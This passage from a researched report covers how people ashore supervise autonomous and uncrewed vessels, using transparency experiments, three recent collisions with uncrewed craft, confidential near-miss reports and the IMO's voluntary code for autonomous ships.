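The participants distinguished between manoeuvres to some extent. They trusted the ship more when it followed the rules and acted at a suitable time, and less when it acted very early or at the last moment. Losing trust in a ship that waits too long is useful, because the operator will be ready to step in. It is less clear that an early turn deserves distrust, since it may be safe and only look odd to someone who would have waited.

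Neither study counted how often people accepted good manoeuvres and stopped bad ones, and ratings are a poor substitute for that count. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, students' trust had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.67 with how often they followed the aid, so differences in trust accounted for only 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

### The argument against relying on transparency

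Sceptics can draw a general argument from these results, and part of it comes from van de Merwe, whose own findings are favourable. In the 2023 presentation, van de Merwe warns that useful information can get lost among irrelevant detail, and that transparency has little effect if the operator has no means of control.

The third nuclear experiment supports the point about noise. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) expect that showing operators everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. They are also unconvinced by the evidence for the most widely used model of transparency, which Tatasciore and colleagues based their displays on. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers applied the model inconsistently and that its effects on situation awareness were weak or absent.

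The point about control concerns what happens after the operator has noticed a fault. To save the ship, the operator must notice the fault, act in time and choose a manoeuvre that works:

P(rescue) = P(notice) × P(in time) × P(works)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding. With invented values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the operator rescues the ship in 25 per cent of cases. A better display that raises the first value to 0.9 increases the rescue rate to 38 per cent. But if the display takes so long to read that the second value drops to 0.4, the rate returns to 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues find that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when the outcome can depend on seconds, as in the Trondheim ferry experiment.

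The most serious objection is that reasons and confidence figures, like markers on a chart, cannot reveal a vessel the software has missed. If the software has not detected a fishing boat, it can steer towards the boat while correctly explaining that a starboard turn will pass another vessel at 0.83 miles. Its confidence may be high because the encounter looks easy without the boat. Pharmer and colleagues set their confidence figures according to the true difficulty of each encounter, but software at sea has to estimate the difficulty from what it has detected. A clear explanation could even do harm if it makes the operator more inclined to agree and less inclined to look elsewhere.

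Operators still need transparency about what the software does. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the aircraft's nose down. The manual did not mention the software, and the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not understand. They also point out that electronic stability control in cars works unnoticed and saves many lives. Drivers never have to correct it, but remote operators, like the pilots, have to step in when the automation is wrong. Even with transparency, a company cannot assume that an operator will catch an error just because the display makes it possible.

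### Other views, warnings and practice with failures

One option is to give operators a view that does not depend on the software's detections, such as the raw radar picture or a camera feed. The raw radar picture will not show a boat that the radar itself has failed to pick up, so catching that kind of miss requires a view from a different sensor.

The evidence for this reply is indirect. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked people to decide whether to close a school because of snow. They had an automatic forecast that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and some also saw the raw data. In one of the two experiments, with 163 participants, the forecasts contained calculation errors that the raw data could reveal. Across both experiments, there was a trend for raw data to help most when the forecasts were less reliable.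 The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study always had the map as an independent source, but still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. An independent view therefore makes an error visible, but the operator has to compare that view with the software's picture, which becomes harder with every extra ship.

A second response is to make the system report when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is approved to operate. These might include limits on fog, waves or traffic. Van de Merwe asks whether supervisors should have to detect when the system leaves this domain or whether the system should tell them, and leaves the question open.

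This reply has the most direct evidence, though not much of it. In the Trondheim experiment, the warning appeared when the ferry met more boats than its software could handle, and operators who had the warning were less likely to take control too late. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a study of in-flight icing in which pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to over-reliance, but commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Operators might likewise take control at every report, which would be acceptable if reports were rare. However, the system can report only what it can measure. It can detect fog, but a boat it has missed may change none of its measurements.

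Training with deliberate failures could prepare operators for such cases. In a simulator, an instructor can remove a boat from the software's picture, or give it a wrong speed, and see whether the trainee notices. Two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues offer weak evidence that practice with errors helps. When 4 of the 32 recommendations to turn were wrong, students followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. When 8 were wrong, they followed 57 per cent of the wrong advice and 75 per cent of the right advice. They got a score after each encounter, so more errors gave them more chances to learn to recognise one. But in the second experiment the errors occurred only in the medium and hard encounters, so the students may just have learned to distrust the aid in difficult traffic.

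A proper test would compare operators who had trained on failures with operators who had not, and would include faults that neither group had practised. It would also have to last long enough for the trained operators to stop expecting a failure, because someone who knows the instructor has hidden a boat will search the radar picture much more carefully than someone on an ordinary night watch.

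## Three collisions with uncrewed boats

In August 2024, two uncrewed boats collided with other vessels in American waters within three days, and a third hit another vessel in a British wind farm in September 2025. The participants in the experiments were looking at a display when the software gave its advice. In these accidents, it is much less clear that anyone was looking at a display or that the software gave any advice.

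| | Baltimore | Lake Erie | Greater Gabbard wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 August 2024 | 10 August 2024 | 19 September 2025 |
| Uncrewed craft | Autonomous boat under test | 4.8-metre research craft | 4.6-metre survey craft |
| Other vessel | Rowing scull | 14-metre motor yacht | 22-metre crew transfer vessel |
| Who was watching the craft | People on a nearby boat | A remote pilot at home | Not yet published |
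| What the automation was doing | Collision avoidance was off | Holding position | Not yet published |

All three boats were small. A cargo ship is far easier to see, but it needs more room to turn and does more damage in a collision. The accidents can show ways supervision fails, but they are weak evidence about how well a fully staffed centre would supervise a 200-metre ship.

### A research craft on Lake Erie

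The craft on Lake Erie was a SeaTrac SP-48, which is shaped like a surfboard. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, was using it to collect water samples a few miles off Monroe, Michigan. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in October 2026.

*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the craft was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it steered back to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a radius of 150 feet (46 metres). It could not assess nearby traffic or take avoiding action.

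A remote pilot ashore had that job. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026), the pilot was working from home, and the craft's navigational cameras and video recording were off. Taken literally, the 2026 code's broad definition would make that home a remote operation centre, so the term implies very little about a site's screens or staffing.

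At about 19:12, the motor yacht ran over the craft at about 20 knots. The impact heeled the yacht and threw its operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. The craft lodged in one of the yacht's propellers and was a total loss, at a cost of about $186,000. Damage to the yacht came to about $100,000.

The yacht's operator had six decades of boating experience but never saw the craft. According to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026), the yacht's radar mast was folded down, he was not monitoring the radio or the chart plotter, and the yacht had no automatic identification system (AIS), the radio equipment with which vessels broadcast their identity and position. The Maritime Executive points out that all this was legal for a yacht of that size.

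The NTSB concluded that he could not easily have perceived the craft. Only about a foot (30 centimetres) of its hull showed above the water, and the waves were three feet high. The fibreglass hull would probably have returned little radar signal, and the craft had no horn or other audible warning. An AIS receiver would have shown the craft's position, but that only helps boats that carry one and have it switched on.

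### The minutes before the impact

At 20 knots, the yacht covered about 10 metres a second. If its operator had spotted the hull 100 metres ahead, he would have had 10 seconds to recognise it and turn.

The remote pilot could have had more time if the craft's cameras had been on. If they could have shown a yacht one nautical mile away, the pilot would have had three minutes before it arrived, three times the longer interval in the Trondheim ferry experiment. A radio call would have gone unheard and the craft had no horn, so the pilot could only have moved the craft. Even at 2 knots, a boat travels about 60 metres in a minute, many times the width of a yacht. The pilot would still have had to judge which way to go, because a craft close to one side of the yacht's path can move into it.

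None of this was possible with the cameras off. The yacht was not transmitting AIS either, and the automation was working as the pilot had instructed, so a glance at the screen would probably have shown only that the craft was inside its circle.

Switching on the cameras would not have been enough unless the pilot looked at them often. If an approaching vessel becomes recognisable at a distance d and travels at a speed v, and the pilot needs a time a to respond, the longest safe gap between looks is

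gap = d / v − a

With a distance of one mile, a speed of 20 knots and one minute to respond, the gap is two minutes. If the camera shows the yacht clearly only at half a mile, the gap shrinks to 30 seconds, and the pilot has to watch almost continuously. People are bad at doing that for hours at a time, so a craft like this needs either frequent changes of pilot or software that detects approaching boats and raises an alarm.

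A clearer view of the software would have helped little here. A fully transparent display of "adapted hold" would have accurately shown the waypoint, the circle and the next correction, but none of these was relevant to the yacht. The only useful information would have been that this mode does not check for traffic. The pilot probably knew that already, but it might have influenced whoever decided how closely someone had to watch the craft.

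Some evidence suggests that light supervision was an accepted way to use the SP-48. Maritime Magazines' *USM and NOAA Utilize SeaTrac USV for Offshore Data Collection* describes another deployment of the same model, in the Gulf of Mexico, and praises the craft for holding position with "minimal remote pilot monitoring". It also quotes a university research director who praises the savings in on-site staff despite "congested coastal corridors". The article is promotional and concerns a different operation, so it does not establish what NOAA told its pilot on Lake Erie. But the pilot's passive watch looks less like one person's lapse if the craft's supporters saw low supervision as a strength.

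### Six recommendations, none about explanations

The NTSB made six recommendations, which Swanson lists by recipient.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Coast Guard | Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance |
| US Coast Guard | Write those standards into federal regulations |
| NOAA | Require uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate |
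| NOAA | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
| NOAA | Match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location |
| SeaTrac | Redesign the SP-48 to make it more visible, as far as practicable |

Three of the six recommendations concern only whether other people can detect the craft, and one concerns the remote pilot. The NTSB did not recommend a display that explains what the software is doing. This is reasonable for a craft whose software made no decisions about traffic, and it does not imply that the NTSB considers such displays useless on ships that choose their own manoeuvres.

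The recommendation on monitoring is the most relevant to remote operation centres, particularly the word "actual". In its incident log, NOAA (2024) refers to the SP-48 as an "autonomous vehicle" and records that the Coast Guard was asking about its lighting and collision-avoidance system two days after the collision. When a vessel can hold its position without help, people may assume it can do other things unaided too. Under the recommendation, NOAA would set the level of supervision by what the craft can do in its present mode. The same craft might need a person watching continuously off Monroe in August and much less attention on an empty stretch of water.

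The recommendations on visibility would help only if the tests include boats like the yacht. A radar reflector does not help an operator whose radar is folded away. A flag, a bright colour or a flashing light might have caught the operator's eye, and he might have heard a horn, although he was travelling at speed with the engines running. NOAA is supposed to test its craft against the traffic they are likely to meet, which near a marina on a summer evening means people navigating by eye.

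No industry-wide standards existed at the time. The U.S. Coast Guard had drafted a circular on good practice in 2020 and had been working on a formal instruction since July 2021, but Swanson quotes the NTSB as finding both still unpublished in October 2026. The Coast Guard did publish a work instruction on overseeing uncrewed, autonomous and remote-control operations in June 2026, though the NTSB evidently still saw a need for national standards.

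### A test in Baltimore with collision avoidance off

Three days before the Lake Erie collision, an autonomous boat in Baltimore hit a rowing scull, a light, narrow racing boat. The operators had switched off the autonomous boat's collision-avoidance system for a test. People were watching from another boat nearby.

Because collision avoidance was off, a display would have had no manoeuvre to explain and could only have shown the system's status. The people who switch a system off for a test know that it is off, but a colleague who joins later may not, and might rely on it. A boat that steers itself along a route looks the same with or without collision avoidance, so a permanent sign, like the rings around the dashboards in MUNIN's prototype, could show whether the system is on.

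Switching off the system also leaves collision avoidance entirely to the people watching. They have to see the other vessel, recognise the danger and get a command to the boat in time. At assumed speeds of 10 knots for the boat and 6 knots for an oncoming scull, the two would close a 100-metre gap in about 12 seconds, less than the shorter time in the Trondheim experiment. The scull may not get out of the way either, because rowers face backwards.

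Observers on a third boat can't use a steady bearing to identify a risk of collision, because this method works only from one of the two vessels that might collide. From the side, two boats can appear to come together when one is about to pass safely behind the other, and the distance between them is hard to judge. A forward-facing camera on the uncrewed boat would let the observers use the steady bearing.

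The Baltimore accident shows that having people nearby does not by itself replace a safeguard they have turned off. The observers were close to the boat and could look around, which the Lake Erie pilot could not, and the boat still hit the scull. Navigators commonly think supervision would be safer with a real view of the water. One accident does not show that the view was worthless, because nobody knows how many collisions observers in support boats have prevented.

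Engineers sometimes have good reasons to disable collision avoidance, for example to measure how a boat follows a route without interruptions. Where the software allows it, they could stop it from steering but leave detection running, so that it still warned the observers about a scull ahead. They could also keep other traffic out of the test area. Both precautions would make it easier to keep a lookout without requiring anyone to understand the software better.

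### A survey craft in the Greater Gabbard wind farm

Investigators have published least about the most recent of the three collisions. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the British counterpart of the NTSB for accidents at sea, gives the basic facts in its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026).

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with X18, an uncrewed craft, in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. Iceni Legend was taking people to a wind turbine, with six on board. X18, which weighed 840 kilograms and belonged to the company XOCEAN, was carrying out an underwater survey. It sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck. Iceni Legend took in water through its damaged port bow but returned to port without help, and nobody was hurt.

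Mason (2026), in *MAIB completes CTV and USV collision probe*, reported the end of the investigation on 23 September 2026, but MAIB was still drafting the full report, which would then go to the parties concerned for 30 days of consultation. The interim report gives no causes and does not specify who was supervising X18, what they could see or whether the craft was steering itself.

Iceni Legend was damaged on its port bow and X18 on its starboard side. This would fit a crossing in which X18 had Iceni Legend to starboard and, under the ordinary rule, had to give way. It would also fit a late turn by either vessel. If survey work limited X18's ability to manoeuvre, Iceni Legend may have had to keep clear instead. But it is unclear whether X18 was surveying, because the text of MAIB's report describes it as conducting a survey while the data sheet lists it as "on passage".

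Visibility is uncertain too. MAIB records clear skies, a half-metre swell, a light wind and "sun low in the sky". The description of the sun is puzzling, because it would have been about 39 degrees above the horizon there, near its highest point of the day. Sunlight can still glare off the water at that angle, but whether it hid X18 depends on Iceni Legend's heading, which MAIB has not published.

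This is the only one of the three accidents in which insight into the software might turn out to matter, depending on what MAIB found.

| Possible finding | Most relevant remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody supervising X18 noticed the other vessel | Alarms, more staff or fewer craft per operator |
| X18's sensors missed the other vessel | A camera or radar view independent of the software |
| The software detected the vessel but misjudged the risk, and the operator accepted its judgement | A display that shows how the software assessed the risk |
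| The operator saw the danger and could not reach the other crew | Agreed radio procedures, or a horn |
| The crew of Iceni Legend could not see X18 in time | A more visible craft, or a slower approach |

More than one of these may be true, and only the third is mainly a problem of transparency. MAIB has looked at the conditions on the day, the regulations, and whether the two vessels could detect and communicate with each other. An investigator would examine these subjects after almost any collision, so their emphasis on visibility and lookout is little indication of MAIB's conclusions.

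The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), a British scheme, publishes seafarers' reports anonymously. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a crew transfer vessel near a wind farm that was heading into the sun's reflection when it hit a low uncrewed craft its crew had not seen. The craft sank immediately, and the damaged vessel reached port. CHIRP gives no date, place or names, and neither CHIRP nor MAIB connects the report with Greater Gabbard, so it cannot fill the gaps in the evidence about what happened to X18.

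CHIRP mainly blames the crew's loss of situation awareness. The crew seem to have relied on sight and made little use of radar or AIS, and CHIRP thinks they should have slowed down in the glare. In the Lake Erie collision, the NTSB gave more weight to the role of the uncrewed craft, which its owner had sent among boats that could not easily detect it.

The difference partly reflects who was on the other vessel. It is fair to expect a professional crew in a wind farm to watch the radar, but the yacht's operator had no duty to switch one on. A remote operator cannot rely on either to notice the craft. The operator of a craft that is hard to see has to assume that approaching vessels have not seen it and move early, which again requires someone to be watching.

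### Why three collisions do not give an accident rate

Comparing these accidents with the record of crewed boats would require either the hours uncrewed craft spend at sea or the distance they cover, along with a complete count of their collisions. Reiner's count of 825 designs and prototypes cannot replace these figures.

Even if three were the complete count, the collision rate would be very uncertain. If collisions happen at random, three in a period are compatible with an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8. The highest plausible rate per hour at sea would thus be about 14 times the lowest. The count could show that uncrewed boats are safer or more dangerous than crewed ones only if the difference were very large.

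These three accidents are not a complete count, only the ones for which civilian investigators published at least some facts. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* covers another collision, between two American military drone boats. It was one of a series of setbacks that led Pentagon leaders to question the programme behind the boats. Successful supervision leaves much less of a record, because there is nothing to investigate if a pilot notices a yacht a mile away and moves the craft 60 metres.

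### What seafarers report in confidence

Accident statistics leave out near misses. CHIRP's reports usually come from one side of an encounter and nobody can check them against recordings, so they are better for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are. Three more CHIRP reports describe problems that did not end in a collision.

CHIRP's *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* describes a large ship in the North Atlantic that met two small autonomous vessels about 45 minutes apart. The crew detected both vessels on radar and AIS from 7 nautical miles away, but they were difficult to see even in mild conditions. The first was directly ahead, with a closest point of approach of about half a mile. The second appeared to be drifting and would have passed 0.2 miles to starboard, so the crew turned to port to increase the distance to 0.4 to 0.5 miles. As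 the ship came closer, the small vessel sped up to about 5 knots and began to cross the ship's bow, and the crew had to turn again at once.

The crew knew where the vessel was but had wrongly concluded that it would stay there. At 5 knots, it would need a little over five minutes to cover the 0.45 miles to the ship's path. CHIRP does not give the ship's speed, but at 15 knots the ship would travel about 1.35 miles in that time. A small vessel that set off when the ship was that far away would arrive just as the ship did.

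CHIRP does not establish whether software or a remote operator chose to accelerate. If it was software, a transparent display could have helped, because an operator who saw the planned track cross the ship's bow could have stopped the vessel before it moved. The ship's crew also needed to know the planned track, but they had no display showing it. CHIRP advises crews to call an autonomous vessel by radio if they are unsure what it will do, even though it may feel odd, because somebody ashore should be listening. This works only if the operator answers in time and knows what the software is about to do.

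CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an incident in a harbour. An uncrewed craft and its support vessel left a fuelling jetty as many sailing boats were coming in, and soon neither had room to manoeuvre safely. CHIRP thinks there was too much traffic for the team to keep track of every boat and what its crew intended to do.

As in Baltimore, having people close by did not prevent the situation. Better information about the software's plan would have come too late, because by then the software may have had no good manoeuvre available. The useful decision was whether to leave the jetty, and CHIRP advises delaying departure if the situation is unclear. CHIRP also notes that a remote operator may control only one vessel at a time, while a master ashore may have several under command. Here, a team with a second boat alongside could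 not manage even one vessel in a crowded harbour.

Some failures begin well before any operator has to react. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* describes a boat that stayed at sea under commercial pressure, although the marine team had warned about worsening weather. Staying out longer took the boat beyond its planned limits, and it capsized in busy waters on the way home. CHIRP asks whether the decision-makers accepted more risk because nobody was on board, and calls on companies to settle who has the final say over sending a boat out and bringing it back.

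The marine team ashore already understood the danger, so a clearer display would not have given them any information they needed. CHIRP observes that remote operations teams often include people with senior qualifications, up to master. On a crewed ship, a master who thinks the weather is too bad can turn for home. In this case, the commercial side of the company kept the boat at sea.

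## The international code for autonomous ships and the duty to intervene

In May 2026, the IMO adopted the first international code for autonomous ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, which excludes small craft and passenger ferries. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are also exempt. The IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The code would not have covered any of the uncrewed boats in the three collisions. It still matters to every remote operation centre, because it sets out what people ashore should be able to do and a binding version is planned.

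### Goals instead of specifications

The code is goal-based. It sets aims and leaves the method to the designer, whereas a traditional safety rule might fix the number of radios on a bridge. Each goal has functional requirements, and many of these have "expected performances" that a surveyor can check. In the navigation chapter, for example, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that people can override the navigation software from anywhere they can control the ship. The expected performance is that the override is simple to operate, is independent of the system it controls, and lets people take control immediately. Designers may choose a button, a lever or something else.

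Only the last of the code's three parts works this way. The second part, which covers human oversight, software, alarms and staffing, sets out principles without expected performances. The chapter on the communication link is in the last part but has no expected performances either. The provisions use "should" instead of "must", and the Administration, the government under whose flag the ship sails, judges compliance with most of them.

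An autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one. This standard is hard to apply to supervision, because neither the MUNIN trials nor the Trondheim ferry experiment had a comparison group navigating from on board. An Administration will find few figures for comparing the reliability of an operator ashore with that of an officer on the bridge.

Goals suit a technology that is still changing, and a fixed limit that makes sense in a harbour could be pointless in mid-ocean. But two Administrations can interpret the same goal differently, and a shipowner can choose which of them to register a ship with.

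The IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before it writes the binding one. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, its safety committee was due to start work in December 2026 on a framework for an "experience-building phase". The IMO is due to start developing the binding code in 2028 and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

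Under the voluntary code, a ship's systems should log enough data to reconstruct both the commands from shore and the software's decisions, and should store it for at least 30 days, one of the few fixed numbers in the code. Researchers could use these logs to measure how often operators overrule the software and how long they take to do so, which has so far been measured mainly in simulators. However, the code gives only the Administration and accident investigators access to the logs, so researchers would depend on governments to share them.

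### Screens and alarms in the centre

A remote operation centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and surveyors test the centre and the ship together. The centre should be secure against intruders and keep tamper-proof records, and its failure should not endanger the ship.

The code lists what operators should know but does not prescribe screens or layouts. Operators should know the state of the link, which systems they can control, and when conditions fall outside the operational envelope (the limits within which the whole ship can operate safely). Only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore should show which one it is. These measures would prevent some of the conflicting orders that Man and Persson's ferry crews feared. The crews also feared that everyone might hesitate, and the measures would help less with that because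 a display can show that the centre is in control even when nobody there is acting.

The alarm principles address several faults from earlier trials. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, which would help when a blackout sets off hundreds. An alert should give operators enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do, so a flag that only changed colour, as in MUNIN, would not be enough. The master should receive alerts at all times, and so would not have to rely on an operator's late call to learn of a problem. In a centre with several ships, the operator should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to another desk.

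Under the code, a system should also detect for itself when it has left its operational design domain, which answers van de Merwe's question about who should notice. An alert should sound when a critical system is about to leave its domain, but neither measure helps when the software has missed a fishing boat.

The code deals only briefly with boredom, which Porathe considers a greater risk than overload. Under the code, watchkeeping duties should be designed "to maintain operational attentiveness", but it does not specify how.

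### Whether operators have to understand the software

Under the code, operators should be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate", and override the system if required. Under a separate principle, software should be "transparent and explainable", including "for all decision-making processes". The code does not specify how well, how quickly or by what means people should be able to understand the system's decisions.

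An operator can understand an output without understanding the reason for it. A line on the chart may clearly show that the ship is going to turn 30 degrees to starboard without showing that an anchored vessel rules out a larger turn. The word "explainable" comes closer to requiring reasons, but the rest of that principle is largely about methods, data sources and design documents that someone can audit. A company might therefore satisfy an auditor with documentation kept in the office while its operators saw only the line on the chart.

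The more specific navigation chapter states that the software should make the information it has obtained and "all analysis" accessible as necessary, which resembles the detection and analysis layers in van de Merwe's display. The expected performances for collision avoidance are that the manoeuvre is timely, is based on an assessment of the risk and does not create a new danger. They do not include letting the operator see the planned manoeuvre, or the reason for it, before the ship begins to turn.

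The master has to approve the voyage plan and should get an alert when circumstances require a deviation from it. But the software may keep the ship within a set distance of the planned route without counting this as a deviation. In the crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn at 12 knots takes own ship a tenth of a mile farther from its route every minute, or 1.2 miles by the time the vessels are closest. With a limit of half a mile, the turn would be a deviation and the master should get an alert. With a limit of 1.5 miles, it might not be. If the ship slowed to 6 knots instead of turning, it would stay on the route. Unless another alert covers the encounter, the master might learn of a manoeuvre to avoid a collision only if it takes the ship past a limit chosen for route-keeping.

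### A master with the means to intervene

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has "the means to intervene when necessary". The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that the code must conform to that convention.

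The master may be on board or in a remote operation centre. A ship can have several masters during a voyage, as it would need under MUNIN's imagined chain of daylight centres, but only one at a time. Each new master should have enough time to learn the situation before taking over.

Under the code, the master should be on board whenever anyone else is. This protects technicians and passengers, but it is hard to reconcile with the chapter on rescue, under which an uncrewed ship that picks up survivors should give them a way to talk to the centre. That implies the master is still ashore. The drafters presumably meant rescue to be an exception, but the code does not include one.

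To intervene successfully, a master ashore needs a working link to the ship, a timely warning, enough understanding of the situation, enough time and the authority to act. The code covers all five, but a surveyor can check some much more easily than others.

| Condition | What the code asks for | How far a surveyor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Working link | Full capacity after any single failure, and constant monitoring of performance | Largely: the surveyor can disconnect one channel and measure the delay |
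| Timely warning | Alerts when a system nears its limits or the ship enters a fallback state | For foreseen problems, but not for objects the software misses |
| Understanding | Outputs that operators can interpret, and explainable software | Hardly: there is no test or standard of understanding |
| Time | "Ample time" to become aware of the situation and take control | The speed of the override, but not whether the time is ample |
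| Authority | One master at a time, clear lines of authority, and the master's overriding authority | On paper, though not under commercial pressure |

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 95 per cent of dangerous encounters, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 77 per cent. In practice they are related, because a storm can weaken the link, set off alarms on several ships and leave less time to deal with each.

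Despite this, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" the software's tasks "without risk to the outcome". Few people could meet that standard. Six of the Trondheim participants took control too late after at most half an hour of monitoring. A company that relied on this principle in its safety case would be assuming that the problem Bainbridge described in 1983 does not exist.

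An Administration could turn the vague conditions into tests without waiting for 2032. Operators should already take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios. In some of these scenarios, the Administration could have the testers hide a boat from the software and record how many operators notice it and how long they need. It could then approve the ship only for waters where the ship normally has more time than the operators needed. The code allows such a test but does not require it.

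### When the link fails

Without a link, a master ashore cannot intervene, however good the display. The code therefore relies first on preventing the loss of the link. The connection should survive any single failure, and the most important data should have priority when capacity drops. The code sets no maximum delay, such as the one second that Man and Persson's specialists suggested for urgent manoeuvres. The centre's certificate comes with a record of the connection performance that the Administration has accepted, so a surveyor can at least compare the delay with the figure recorded for that ship.

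A second channel helps greatly if the two fail independently. If each is down 1 per cent of the time, a ship with one channel is out of contact for 88 hours a year, and a ship with both is out of contact for 53 minutes. But two satellite channels that share an antenna or a power supply can fail together, and then the second adds little. The code's risk assessment should include foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

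When prevention fails, the ship should enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined in advance for when it cannot stay within its operational envelope. It might hold its position, follow a safe track or anchor. The fallback should avoid harm to other ships. The Trondheim ferry showed that stopping can put a vessel in another's path, so a ship may need more than one fallback. The ship should also notify its operators when it enters a fallback state. If the cause is a lost link, the notice cannot reach them over that link. Their screens will show that the link is down, but they will have to infer what the ship is doing, perhaps using a simulated copy of its software, as Porathe proposed.

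The Dutch research institute MARIN studied remote navigation on inland waterways and was more cautious. It regards a total loss of the data connection as a critical concern unless proven otherwise. It advises keeping a competent operator in the wheelhouse unless there is a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. Rivers and canals leave little room for error, so this advice may be too strict for the open sea, but it does require the company to show that the fallback works before removing the crew.

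### How many ships one person may control

The code does not limit how many ships one operator can supervise. A centre needs a separate staffing document for each ship and, if it operates several, a joint watchkeeping plan. Every Administration that issued a staffing document must approve the plan. A centre with ships under three flags therefore needs three approvals, and the strictest government could in effect decide for all of them. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may also trigger a review.

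British practice is simpler. According to CHIRP, each remote operator may control only one vessel, though a master can command several. The rule's effect depends on whether "control" includes supervision. If it does, the rule excludes the fleets that companies such as Gilissen's hope to run. If it means only steering, an operator could not steer two vessels at once but could still watch five others that steer themselves. The Trondheim results give some support to the stricter reading when time is short, but they provide little evidence about the open ocean.

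The rule also leaves a problem for the master, who may be responsible for several vessels. *MGN 703* (2024), guidance from the British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), covers small uncrewed workboats. It advises operators that the master has to be present at a centre and readily available to take control. A master with several vessels can be available to each of them, but not to all at the same time. Suppose each vessel needs the master 2 per cent of the time, about half an hour a day, at unrelated moments. With three vessels, two or more would need the master at the same time for about 10 hours a year. With six, this would rise to about 50 hours. Bad weather would raise both figures, because it affects neighbouring vessels together.

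The British MCA guidance protects the master's authority more firmly than the code does. Under the code, a company's safety procedures should maintain the master's overriding authority, while the guidance states that nobody, including the owner, may stop the master from taking a decision that safety requires. CHIRP reported a case in which a survey boat capsized after staying out under commercial pressure. The guidance would have given a master ashore clear grounds to bring the boat back.

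The MCA's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1* contains an exemption, valid until the end of 2027, for uncrewed vessels from 2.5 metres to just under 4.5 metres long. Among other conditions, a person must supervise the craft constantly and be able to take control at any time. X18, the survey craft that sank in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, was 10 centimetres too long to qualify. Constant supervision is a much clearer rule than "ample time", though it would be expensive for a ship that spends two weeks crossing an ocean.

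### A certificate for the desk

Under the code, remote operators should meet at least the standards of the international convention on seafarers' training, and have extra training in remote operation and in the particular ship. The gamers in Trondheim would not qualify, even though they rescued the simulated ferry as well as the navigators did. The requirement seems sensible for cargo ships, because an operator also has to understand stability, weather and the COLREGs, which the experiment hardly tested.

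The wording of these requirements was still under discussion 14 months before the code's adoption, when *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (Germany and others, 2025) offered a new text for the chapter on people. The proposal came from the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, together with organisations of shipmasters, transport workers and nautical professionals.

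Britain has begun to pilot its own scheme, the MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025), for operators of uncrewed vessels under 24 metres. Candidates need an ordinary seafarer's certificate and then a remote operator's certificate at one of two levels. According to the MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025), an operator at the operational level can keep a navigational watch, but only one at the management level can serve as master. To move up, an operator has to gain experience in a centre and take a second course. The scheme does not yet include engineers, although the Nordic ferry study suggests a centre will need their judgement as well.

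To keep the certificate, an operator needs 400 hours of remote work over at least 50 days in five years, plus a refresher course. Someone working eight-hour shifts could complete the hours in ten weeks and do no remote work for the rest of the five years. Quiet watches also count towards the hours, so an operator could meet the requirement without ever taking control from the software, which is the skill most likely to fade.

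The training topics in MCA guidance cover much of what the MUNIN participants found difficult. Operators learn how screens affect their judgement of distance and motion, how delay affects steering, and what to do when the link is lost. They have to demonstrate the procedure for handing over a watch or transferring control to another centre, but for intervening in automated navigation they have to explain their responsibility. A trainee could explain it well and still fail to notice that a ship has turned 10 degrees when it should have turned 30.

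### A fatal collision after the link fails

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) examines a hypothetical accident in which an operator cannot meet the duty to intervene. The operator is steering a crewless cargo ship from shore and sees that it will collide with a crewed vessel. The link fails before the operator can send a command. The ship detects the failure and switches to its own collision-avoidance system.

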